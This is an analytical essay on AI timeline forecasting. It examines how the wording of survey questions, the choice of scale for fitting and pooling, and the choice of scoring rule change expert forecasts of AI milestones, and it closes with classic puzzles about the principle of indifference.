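Some respondents misread the fixed-years question. Grace and colleagues found that 196 people, 7% of the total, gave probabilities that fell over time, even though the chance of arrival by a later year can't be lower than the chance by an earlier one. These people may have given the chance of arrival within each separate period. The researchers removed such answers where they could recognise them, but some would look like ordinary answers. For example, someone who meant 10% for the first decade, 20% for the second and 30% for the next two combined would give rising numbers, and the analyst would read a 30% chance within forty years instead of 60%. This mistake would make the fixed-years dates too late without affecting the other format. Nobody knows how many such answers went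 undetected.

People may also give later dates because they start near zero for any dramatic event and adjust upwards too little. If each answer were 60% of the person's real probability, a belief of 50% within twenty years would come out as 30%, the figure in the data. The answers at ten and forty years would also fit if the real probabilities were 17% and 83%. But the same rule would cap every answer at 60%, and more than a quarter of the respondents gave retail automation a 100% chance by 2073. The effect would therefore have to be strong for strange events and weak for familiar ones, which is plausible but makes the explanation harder to test. Researchers could test it by asking a third group for the probability that the milestone has *not* happened within twenty years. If people start low whatever the event, this group's answers would also be too low, and the implied arrival dates would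 be too early.

These explanations all attribute the difference to the fixed-years format, but it may instead come from the fixed-probabilities format, which asks for a number of years from now. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggested that people who count forward from the present stop too soon. If so, asking for a calendar year should give later dates. A few respondents did answer with a calendar year, such as 2033, but they chose to do so themselves, so comparing their answers with the rest would be weak evidence.

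Asking for the year of a 90% chance also suggests that there is one. A sceptic asked about fixed years can write 5%, but one asked for a year must invent a date or write "never", and almost nobody wrote "never". The researchers recorded "never" as 100 million years, so one such answer among roughly 850 would raise the average wait by more than 100,000 years. The average wait for a 50% chance of all tasks was about 1,300 years, so no one can have answered "never". For a 90% chance it was 457,000 years, which corresponds to about four such answers.

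Unstable beliefs probably contribute too, because the form of the question would have less effect on someone with a firm forecast. But instability alone would shift answers in both directions, and the difference went the same way in three surveys of researchers and in the tests on online workers. One of the other mechanisms is therefore needed to explain the direction.

### Has either format been more accurate?

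Grace and colleagues combine the two formats with equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, but a framing effect doesn't show which wording is more reliable.

Recent events seem to favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that progress was faster than AI experts had expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% on one batch of them soon after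 the survey closed.

Neither result shows which format is more accurate, however. When progress is faster than almost everyone expects, any change that makes forecasts earlier will improve them, even one that adds a new error. The milestones also depend on the same research and computing power, so thirty early arrivals are much weaker evidence than thirty independent successes would be. Scoring only the milestones that have already arrived would also be a mistake, because it favors the format that gives earlier dates.

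Older forecasts suggest that the other question format could have the advantage. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey. The later surveys put 15 of the tasks further into the future and three closer. Some researchers had apparently been too optimistic about the 15 tasks in 2016.

A fairer comparison is now possible because the ten-year questions from 2016 came due in 2026. For each task, an analyst could count how many people in each group were on the right side of 50%. The fixed-years group gave these probabilities directly. In the other group, anyone whose wait for a 50% chance was ten years or less would count as giving at least 50%. This method needs no curve and would include tasks that are not yet feasible. However, it would be hard to judge the tasks that no lab has attempted, because the survey counts a task as feasible if one of the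 best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between forecasts for all tasks and all occupations is much larger than the gap between question formats, and it appears within each format. In the 2023 answers, the median number of years until a 50% chance was twenty for tasks and seventy for occupations. When the question asked for the probability within twenty years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

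The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations could be read as the survey's largest scale effect. Adamczewski regards the two questions as framings of one event, and Grace and colleagues write that doing every task seems to imply that every occupation has already been automated or is close to it. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A consistent person then can't expect the occupations to come later, but the survey's forecasts put them 56 to 104 years later.

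Moving from tasks to occupations isn't a change of variable, though, because no formula converts the date of one into the date of the other. The two questions also differ in several ways besides asking about tasks or occupations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap by itself. Suppose a person gives all tasks a 30% chance within twenty years if science is undisturbed, and accepts that occupations would follow. Their probability for all occupations must then be at least 30% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. For it to be as low as 2%, they would have to think disruption about 93% likely.

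The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting all occupations, respondents forecast four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about the hardest case first may well lead them to give a later date for all occupations. Respondents who forecast all tasks did not have to name the hardest task beforehand. Grace and colleagues also suggest, from their experience of testing the questions, that people may include physical work when they think of occupations but not of tasks, or may forecast when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. In either case, respondents would be forecasting different events, so giving different dates would not be inconsistent.

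The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending those rates gave a third estimate, a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. The later date could still be right, because this estimate concerns single areas of research, and automating the last occupation may depend on the slowest area.

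To find the cause, AI Impacts could ask some people about all occupations with the instruction on disruption but without the preceding questions. Until someone does this, quoting either date alone is risky, yet readers usually see only one. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

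### A forecast level and a forecast date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists both what level the 80% time horizon would reach by a given date and when it would reach a given level. This time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures it.

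Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7.1 months. The median expert date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.23 doublings over the three to four years from the end of 2026, or one every two and a half to three years, roughly. The other groups' answers also imply a slowdown.

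| Group | Median horizon at end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours | Doubling time until end of 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 10 to 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 29 to 39 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7 to 8 years |

The three groups nearly agree about the level and differ by nine years about the date.

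This evidence does not show that the experts are incoherent. Because the record horizon never falls, the probability that it reaches a threshold by a given date must equal the probability that it is at or above that threshold on that date. But the panel forecast the level at the end of 2026 and the date for a different level, so a person who expects progress to slow can consistently give both answers. They may think that easy improvements will run out, or that METR will struggle to measure longer tasks.

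Disagreement within the panel can't produce the pattern on its own, however. Suppose each expert expected a steady doubling time, but they disagreed about its length. An expert with a shorter doubling time would give both a higher level and an earlier date, so the same expert would be in the middle on both questions. The median level of 3.4 hours would then imply a median date of September 2027. Since the actual median was 2030, some experts must have expected a slowdown or given conflicting answers. We can't tell from the medians how many did either, because the people who gave high levels may not be the people who gave late dates. Asking each expert for the horizon at the end of 2030 would distinguish the two explanations, because anyone who puts the median date for eight hours in 2030 or earlier must put the median level at the end of 2030 at eight hours or more.

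Later evidence gives little support to the forecast of a slowdown, though the forecast was defensible. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was almost the experts' end-of-year median, with more than seven months left. If the horizon doubled every 7.1 months from then, it would pass eight hours around the end of February 2027. To pass eight hours only in 2030, it would have to double every 32 to 41 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes further evidence against a slowdown, a November 2026 METR report which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The experts couldn't have used that report in the spring, so it helps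 show whether their forecast was right, but not whether it was consistent.

Some forecasters expect growth in the time horizon to speed up, not slow down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note strong disagreement about how much this growth should speed up as computing power and algorithms improve, and say that this can lead to vastly different predictions. Knowing what time horizon someone predicts for the end of 2026 is therefore little help in working out when they expect a much longer one.

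### The panel's date for AGI

In the same wave, the panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

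The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert date of 2050, but this date assumes that the event happens before 2100. The experts gave that a median probability of 80%. To remove the assumption, multiply:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, given before 2100).

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
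| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That year is between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057 by linear interpolation. The unconditional 90% quantile is after 2100, although the conditional forecast covers only dates before 2100. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional probability of arrival by 2047 is 40%.

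Multiplying the group's medians gives only an approximation, because experts who doubt that AGI will come this century may also give later dates when asked to assume that it will. The exact method is to multiply each expert's own two answers and then take the median.

The 2024 edition of the survey of AI researchers gave 2042 for machines that do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. The panel's date for AGI is fifteen years later. Such machines would also meet the panel's definition of AGI, so one person couldn't consistently give both dates. But different people gave them, and the 2042 date assumes that nothing seriously disrupts science. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be well after the technology exists.

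## Which steps of fitting, averaging and scoring depend on the scale?

The 2023 survey's headline year for all tasks, 2047, is when the average probability across the curves fitted to each respondent's answers reached 50%. Other researchers average dates instead of probabilities, and an analyst may score the forecasts once a milestone has arrived. The results of fitting, averaging and scoring can each depend on whether the analyst works in years, log years or rates, even if every forecaster is consistent.

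### Fitting a curve to three answers

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50, which were the median answers for all tasks in the fixed-probabilities format. Many CDFs pass through these three points, but no lognormal does, because the median of a lognormal is always the geometric mean of its 10% and 90% quantiles, which here is 15.8 years. An analyst who wants a lognormal must accept some error and decide how to measure it. These are the lognormals with the smallest sum of squared errors on each of four measures.

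| Error measured in | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 6.9 years | 18.6 years | 50 years | 0.2% |
| Log years | 5.4 years | 17.1 years | 54 years | 0.8% |
| Rates (1/T) | 5.0 years | 18.8 years | 71 years | 1.5% |
| Probability | 6.1 years | 18.8 years | 58 years | 0.5% |

In years, a 10% miss on the last answer (50 years) is an error of five years, while a 10% miss on the first (5 years) is an error of only half a year, so the fit stays close to the last. In rates, the three answers are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02 a year, and the fit matches the first almost exactly but puts the last at 71 years instead of 50. The chance of arrival within two years, which none of the questions covered, varies sevenfold with the choice of scale.

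Only the error in probability is independent of the scale. It compares the curve's probabilities at the three dates with 10%, 50% and 90%, and those probabilities stay the same when the dates become rates. But the forecast stays the same only if the analyst also converts the family of curves. If a wait is lognormal, so is the rate, but this doesn't hold for gamma curves. An analyst who fits gamma curves to waits and then to rates will get two different forecasts, however they measure the error.

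Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves to the waits and minimised the squared error in probability. The gamma family has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when the curve couldn't match all three, it tended to fit two closely and ignore the 10% or 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error treats this as a ten-point miss, no worse than 60% in place of 50%, although the odds differ by a factor of 777. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

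−Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. It penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily and, like squared error in probability, doesn't depend on the scale of the variable.

Minimizing squared error produced extremely bad fits for more than 15% of the responses, but correcting this hardly changed the survey's combined forecast. Replacing the gamma with other standard families, or with flexible curves that pass through all three points, also made little difference. This is partly because most of the original fits were acceptable, but Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect. The finding is more reassuring about the headline dates than about very early arrival, because probabilities of 0.2% and 1.5% look much the same on a plot of the whole CDF.

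### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Suppose two forecasters have lognormal beliefs about a wait T, with medians of 10 and 40 years and a standard deviation of 1 for ln T. An analyst can average their probabilities at each date or average their dates at each probability.

| Method | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the CDFs, on any scale | 4.1 years | 20 years | 97 years | 13% |
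| Average the quantiles in years | 6.9 years | 25 years | 90 years | 5% |
| Average the quantiles in log years | 5.6 years | 20 years | 72 years | 8% |
| Average the quantiles as rates | 4.4 years | 16 years | 58 years | 12% |

Averaging the CDFs is scale-invariant because each forecaster's probability for an event is the same on every scale. Averaging quantiles means averaging values, so the result depends on the scale, as it does for any other mean. The medians of 10 and 40 years average to 25 years on the original scale and 20 years on the log scale. As rates they are 0.1 and 0.025 per year, which average to 0.0625 per year, or 16 years.

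The same problem can make two groups look far apart. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the American public when AI systems would have subjective experience. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups, but the mean was 2101 for the researchers and 2179 for the public. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups using a test that depends only on the order of people's forecasts, so the result would be the same in log years.

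Some rules for combining probabilities depend on the scale. If two people give 10% and 40% to arrival within ten years, the geometric mean is 20%. The geometric mean of their probabilities for a longer wait, 90% and 60%, is 73%. These add up to only 93%, so the result depends on whether the analyst averages the probabilities of short waits or of low rates. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 21% for arrival within ten years either way. Adamczewski considered that method for the survey but found it unusable, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the group's result.

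Researchers also disagree about which average is more accurate. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that the two averages have the same mean but that the quantile average always has a lower variance. The means match because the mean of any distribution is the average of all its quantiles, but they match only on the scale the analyst used for averaging. In the example, averaging the CDFs gives a mean of 41 years, as does averaging quantiles in years, but averaging quantiles in log years gives a mean of 33 years. In forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average outperformed the averaged probabilities, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

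Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reached a conclusion much less favourable to quantile averaging. The variance of an averaged CDF is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means, so it increases when they disagree, but the variance of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart their means are. If the two medians in the example were 10 and 1,000 years, averaging the quantiles in log years would give a median of 100 years and the same relative spread as before, as if the forecasters had agreed.

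Cooke tested both methods on 49 studies in which experts had answered 580 questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 studies, and the averaged CDF in only two. But the quantile averages were about twice as informative. On a score that multiplies accuracy by informativeness, the two methods were almost equal, with means of 0.14 and 0.15. Averaging quantiles therefore gives more precise forecasts but carries a high risk of overconfidence. That risk outweighs the added precision in forecasts of distant technology, where experts disagree widely and have few past outcomes to learn from. Averaging quantiles also requires the analyst to choose a scale.

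### Taking the median

With an odd number of forecasters, an analyst who takes medians can combine either probabilities or dates, because the median probability at each date and the median date at each probability give the same curve. Adamczewski noticed that the two curves matched, suspected a theorem and asked readers for a proof. The result follows from the equivalence used in the earlier group test, that a person's p-quantile is at most t exactly when their probability for t is at least p.

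Let there be 2k + 1 forecasters with CDFs Fᵢ and quantiles Qᵢ(p). Let M(t) be the median of their probabilities at t. The median of an odd number of values is at most t exactly when at least k + 1 of them are. The following statements are therefore equivalent:

- The median of the Qᵢ(p) is at most t.
- At least k + 1 forecasters have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
- At least k + 1 forecasters have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p.
- M(t) is at least p.
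- The p-quantile of M is at most t.

This is true for every t, so the median of the p-quantiles equals the p-quantile of M. The proof doesn't require smooth or strictly increasing CDFs. The result is also scale-invariant for continuous distributions, because both increasing and decreasing changes of variable keep the middle forecaster in the middle.

With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle values, and the median of the CDFs can then differ from the median of the quantiles. For the two forecasters with medians of 10 and 40 years, the median is just the mean, so combining the CDFs gives 20 years and combining the quantiles gives 25. The analyst can make the two methods agree by always taking the earlier of the two middle dates when combining quantiles and the higher of the two middle probabilities when combining CDFs. An earlier date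 corresponds to a higher rate, so an analyst working in rates has to reverse the rule. In a survey of hundreds of people, the two middle values are usually so close that the choice between them doesn't matter.

The choice between mean and median matters much more. Suppose five people give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 80% and 95% for some date. The mean is 37% and the median is 5%. If they give 30%, 90%, 97%, 99% and 99% for a later date, the mean is 83% and the median is 97%. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone examined: the median started below the mean and eventually overtook it, so the median forecast was more concentrated. The pattern was strongest for the automation of all occupations. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves formed one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so neither the mean nor the median describes a typical respondent.

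Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of median pooling as high and that of the curve family as minimal. The new method gives an 80% chance of automation by 2103, while the original gives the same chance by 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations. This comparison doesn't isolate either effect, because the new method changes both the pooling and the curves and also merges the two questions. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same answer whether it is taken over probabilities or over years, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* offers a better reason: when experts are independent and well calibrated, the median of their probabilities is better calibrated than the mean. AI researchers are unlikely to be independent, since they read the same papers and use the same models.

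### Multiplying densities

Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, multiplies the forecasters' densities after raising each to a power:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ · f₂(x)^w₂ · … · fₙ(x)^wₙ.

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the forecasters' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, so it favours values that every forecaster finds plausible. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) requires positive weights that sum to one and proves that the product can then always be rescaled into a proper distribution.

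The sum of the weights also determines whether the method is scale-invariant. A change of variable multiplies every density by a factor J, so it multiplies the product by J raised to the sum of the weights. A correctly restated density is multiplied by J itself, so the weights must sum to one unless J is constant, as it is when years are converted to months. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes the same algebra in another setting: if the weights sum to one, multiplying every opinion by a common positive function before pooling gives the same result as multiplying the pooled opinion by it afterwards.

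Suppose two forecasters both hold the lognormal belief with a median of ten years, and an analyst pools their forecasts by multiplying the densities, giving each a weight of 1. The pooled median is ten years if the densities are over log years, 6.1 years if they are over years, and 16.5 years if they are over rates. In two of the three cases, pooling changes the median even though the forecasters agree completely.

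Analysts have a good reason to want larger weights, though. If two people reach the same view from separate evidence, the group should be more confident than either of them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) handles this by adding a prior, the distribution that everyone would have held without their own evidence. The analyst pools the ratio of each density to the prior and then multiplies by the prior:

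f(x) ∝ f₀(x) · (f₁(x)/f₀(x))^w₁ · … · (fₙ(x)/f₀(x))^wₙ.

The factor J cancels in each ratio and appears once in the prior f₀, so the method is scale-invariant for any weights. If the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, the correct weights are 1. Their evidence usually overlaps, so the weights should be smaller. However, everyone has to agree on the prior, and a prior that is flat in years isn't flat in log years.

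Even weights that sum to one can depend on the scale if the analyst calculates them from the densities. De Carvalho and colleagues tried choosing weights to maximise the entropy of the pooled distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. In an example with four experts, this gave one expert all the weight. The entropy of a continuous distribution is the average of −ln f(x), which changes with the scale, so the same procedure could pick a different expert if the variable were changed. Choosing weights to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pooled distribution and the individual ones avoids this dependence on the scale.

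### Scoring a forecast on two scales

If the wait turns out to be 10 years, a forecast of 4 years is off by 6 and a forecast of 18 years is off by 8, so the forecast of 4 is better. When the errors are measured in log years, they are 0.92 and 0.59, so the forecast of 18 is better.

Two common scores extend this comparison to whole distributions. The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the density at the outcome y. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

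∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where the bracketed term is 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error. Lower is better for both. The table scores two lognormal forecasts with medians of 4 and 18 years, each with a standard deviation of 1 for ln T, when the outcome is ten years.

| Score | Median of 4 years | Median of 18 years |
|---|---|---|
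| CRPS in years | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| CRPS in log years | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Logarithmic score in years | 3.64 | 3.39 |
| Logarithmic score in log years | 1.34 | 1.09 |

Changing the scale reverses the CRPS ranking of the two forecasts. It also changes their logarithmic scores, but the gap between them remains 0.25 because both densities at the outcome are multiplied by the same factor, which adds the same constant to both scores. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives this proof and an example from weather forecasting in which the CRPS ranking reverses. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed. In the example, one forecast has the better CRPS for wind speed when the outcome is below 11.5, and for wind power when the speed is below 11.9. Between those two speeds, the ranking depends on whether the evaluator scores speed or power.

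Du concludes that every evaluation should include the logarithmic score. But that score requires a density, and many forecasters give only quantiles, so the analyst has to fit a curve first. If the milestone in the fitting example arrived after exactly two years, the logarithmic scores of the curve fitted in years and the one fitted in rates would differ by 1.5, six times the gap in the table, although both curves represent the same three answers. The score also penalizes occasional bad forecasts very heavily, and it is infinite if a forecaster gave the outcome a density of zero.

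Both versions of the CRPS are proper, so a forecaster has no reason to misreport under either. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) proves that a scoring rule stays proper if the evaluator applies the same continuous one-to-one change to the forecast and the outcome. The evaluator may then multiply the score by a positive number or add a constant, but may not change it in any other way. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself, for example, rewards overconfidence. In a simulation in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023), a forecaster who believed the spread was 1 would have expected the best score by reporting 0.9.

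When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, however, taking logs first changes which summary has the best expected score, as Tyralis and Papacharalampous show. The forecaster with a median of ten years should answer 16.5 if the error is measured in years and ten if it is measured in log years. Under absolute error, the median is the best answer on either scale, and only the ranking of other answers changes.

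Checking calibration doesn't require choosing a scale. The evaluator takes the value of the forecaster's CDF at the outcome, which is 0.82 for the forecast with a median of 4 years and 0.28 for the other. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. An increasing change of scale leaves each value v unchanged, and a decreasing one turns it into 1 − v, so evenly spread values remain evenly spread.

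Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, used this value to build a scale-invariant version of the CRPS, v² − v + 1/3, so that they could compare experts across questions with different physical units. The score has a serious weakness as a reward. It is best when v is 0.5, so a forecaster whose outcomes all fell exactly at the median would beat one whose values of v were spread evenly, as they should be. It also doesn't distinguish a forecaster who is always slightly too high from one who errs equally in both directions. Nane and Cooke therefore use it to test whether an expert is statistically accurate.

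### When a decision's costs justify a scale

For an arrival date, the CRPS adds up the squared errors of the forecaster's probabilities for "arrived by x" over every date x. The scale determines how much each date counts. In years, the interval from 5 to 6 counts as much as the interval from 50 to 51. In log years, the earlier interval counts about nine times as much. Shahroudi and colleagues start with the weights and derive the scale from them. If an evaluator knows how much each date matters, there is a scale on which the ordinary CRPS gives exactly those weights.

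The losses that follow from a decision can determine the weights. If a government loses the same amount for every year its preparations are early or late, errors in years measure its loss. If it can still adjust plans for the 2070s but not for the next five years, it has reason to give near dates more weight. When the losses are too complicated to write down, Shahroudi and colleagues propose training a neural network to learn the weights from the results of past decisions. However, this approach justifies a scale for one decision, and a published forecast has many users with different losses.

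Bosse and colleagues studied how this choice affects epidemic forecasts. Suppose a model misjudges the growth rate by 0.1 a week over four weeks. Its forecast of case counts will be 49% too high if the model overestimates growth and 33% too low if it underestimates growth, so scoring the counts penalizes the overestimate more. On the log scale, both errors have size 0.4. In general, the error in the logarithm of the count equals the error in the average growth rate times the length of the forecast, so scoring the logarithm amounts to scoring the growth rate.

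They then scored seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 locations, from March 2021 to December 2022. They added one to every count before taking logs, to avoid the logarithm of zero. For a single forecast, the models' ranking was mostly the same on both scales, but when they averaged over many forecasts, relative performance differed considerably between the scales. Large countries and missed peaks dominated the average on the ordinary scale, while small countries and failures to predict a rise from low numbers counted for more on the log scale. The hub's combined forecast came first on both scales.

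The difference between single and average scores matters whenever forecasts differ greatly in size. If a forecaster misses nine AI milestones by two years each and one by forty, the forty-year miss accounts for more than two thirds of the total error in years. On a log scale, it might count no more than the others if that milestone was far in the future and the rest were near.

Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on more than one scale and asking decision-makers which errors matter to them. This is sensible, provided the evaluator chooses the scales before seeing the results, because otherwise a team can pick the scale on which its own model scores best.

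### Scales built into protocols

Some procedures use a scale that participants may never notice. Cooke's Classical Model asks experts for quantiles on questions with known answers and weights the experts by their performance. TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles* explains that the model then averages the experts' distributions, not their quantiles. An expert's weight is the product of two scores. The accuracy score is based on how many true values fall between each pair of quantiles, so it is scale-invariant. The informativeness score measures how far the expert's distribution departs from a background distribution that the analyst chooses. Nane and Cooke use a uniform background over a range slightly wider than that of all the answers. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts can use a log-uniform background, which is flat on the log scale.

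Suppose one expert gives 2, 4 and 8 years as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of a waiting time, another gives 40, 50 and 60, and the background distribution runs from 1 to 100 years. Their informativeness scores are 2.4 and 1.1 if the background is uniform, but 0.8 and 1.9 if it is log-uniform. If the experts are equally accurate and the analyst weights them on this question alone, switching from the uniform to the log-uniform background reduces the first expert's share of the weight from 68% to 30%. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because accuracy scores vary far more between experts than informativeness scores do.

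The background also determines the curve between the quantiles. Suppose an expert's median is 10 years and their 95% quantile is 100 years. Of the probability between those two quantiles, a uniform background puts 22% before year 30, and a log-uniform background puts 48% there.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, whoever writes a numerical question sets a range and chooses a linear or logarithmic axis. Forecasters then use sliders to shape a curve on that axis. If the curve is symmetric, ten years before its centre and ten years after are equally likely on a linear axis, while half and double the central time are equally likely on a logarithmic one. Two people who leave the curve symmetric, one on each kind of axis, can therefore submit quite different forecasts without intending to.

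The choice of axis affects Metaculus's baseline score but not its peer score. The peer score compares forecasters' logarithmic scores with each other, so the scale cancels. The baseline score compares a forecaster with a roughly flat distribution on the question's axis. With a range of 1 to 100 years, a distribution that is flat on the logarithmic axis has 4.3 times the density at five years of one that is flat on the linear axis. The same forecast therefore gets a lower baseline score on the logarithmic axis if the event happens at five years, and a higher one if it happens at fifty.

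## Is there a right scale for a forecaster who knows nothing?

People often represent complete ignorance with a flat distribution, like the one behind Metaculus's baseline score. They justify this by the principle of indifference, which says that someone with no reason to think one possibility more probable than another should give them equal probabilities. The principle works well for the six faces of a die but badly for a continuous quantity, such as the time until an event, because a distribution that is flat in years is not flat in log years, and someone who knows nothing about the time knows nothing about its logarithm either.

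### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem in 1989 with a factory that makes cubes. An outsider knows only that the sides are at most 2 cm long. If every length from 0 to 2 cm is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. Such a cube has a volume of at most 1 cm³, so if every volume from 0 to 8 cm³ is equally likely, the chance is 1/8. If every face area from 0 to 4 cm² is equally likely, the chance is 1/4.

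These are three probabilities for one event, so an outsider who used them all as betting prices would face a sure loss. Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, had published a similar puzzle in 1889. It asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the two ends are random points on the circumference, 1/2 if every distance from the centre is equally likely, and 1/4 if the midpoint is a random point in the disc. (Partition dependence, the pull towards equal probabilities for all the bins in a survey, makes people's answers vary in much the same way.)

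### Four replies

The British scientist Harold Jeffreys found a rule for choosing a prior that gives the same answer on every scale. For an unknown quantity θ, Jeffreys' rule sets the prior density to

f(θ) ∝ √I(θ),

where I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how well the data would distinguish θ from nearby values. Rewriting θ as φ multiplies the information by (dθ/dφ)². Its square root therefore changes by |dθ/dφ|, which is the factor that the density rule requires. One analyst can apply the rule to sides and another to volumes, and they will get the same distribution.

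However, the rule needs a statistical model of the data, and the cube puzzle doesn't include one. Suppose the outsider will measure the cube's side with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every length. The information is then constant in the side, so the prior is flat in the side and the chance is 1/2. If the outsider will instead measure how much water the cube displaces, with the same typical error for every volume, the prior is flat in the volume and the chance is 1/8. Each answer stays the same when the variable is changed, but which answer the rule gives depends on the measuring instrument, which has no influence on what the factory makes.

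The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued from symmetry that if restating a problem leaves a person's knowledge unchanged, the probabilities should stay the same. In 1973 he applied this to Bertrand's chord by imagining straws thrown onto a circle. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them, and only the solution with a chance of 1/2 meets this condition. But someone who picks the two ends of each chord by spinning a pointer will still get a long chord a third of the time, because that procedure has different symmetries.

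For the cubes, an obvious symmetry is that the unit of length shouldn't matter. This leads to a density proportional to one over the side, which is flat in the logarithm of the side. The logarithm of the volume is three times as large, so the density is also flat in log volume, and the conflict disappears. But this density gives the same weight to sides between 0.01 and 0.1 cm as to sides between 0.1 and 1 cm, and the same again to every smaller tenfold range, so the total is infinite. The outsider therefore has to add a smallest possible side, and the forecast depends on which one they choose. A minimum of 0.1 cm gives a 77% chance that the side is at most 1 cm, while a minimum of 0.5 cm gives 50%. The maximum of 2 cm is also a known length, so the symmetry isn't exact, and someone has to decide that it is close enough.

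Podobnik and Živko show that such symmetries guarantee a consistent answer only for a limited class of problems. After a suitable change of variable, changing the unknown parameter must only shift the distribution of the data. The time until a particle decays qualifies, since halving the decay rate shifts the distribution of the logarithm of the time by a fixed amount. Counts of events don't qualify, including the count of zero that a forecaster has when waiting for something unprecedented. For small counts, Podobnik and Živko suggest that it may be best to give no number at all.

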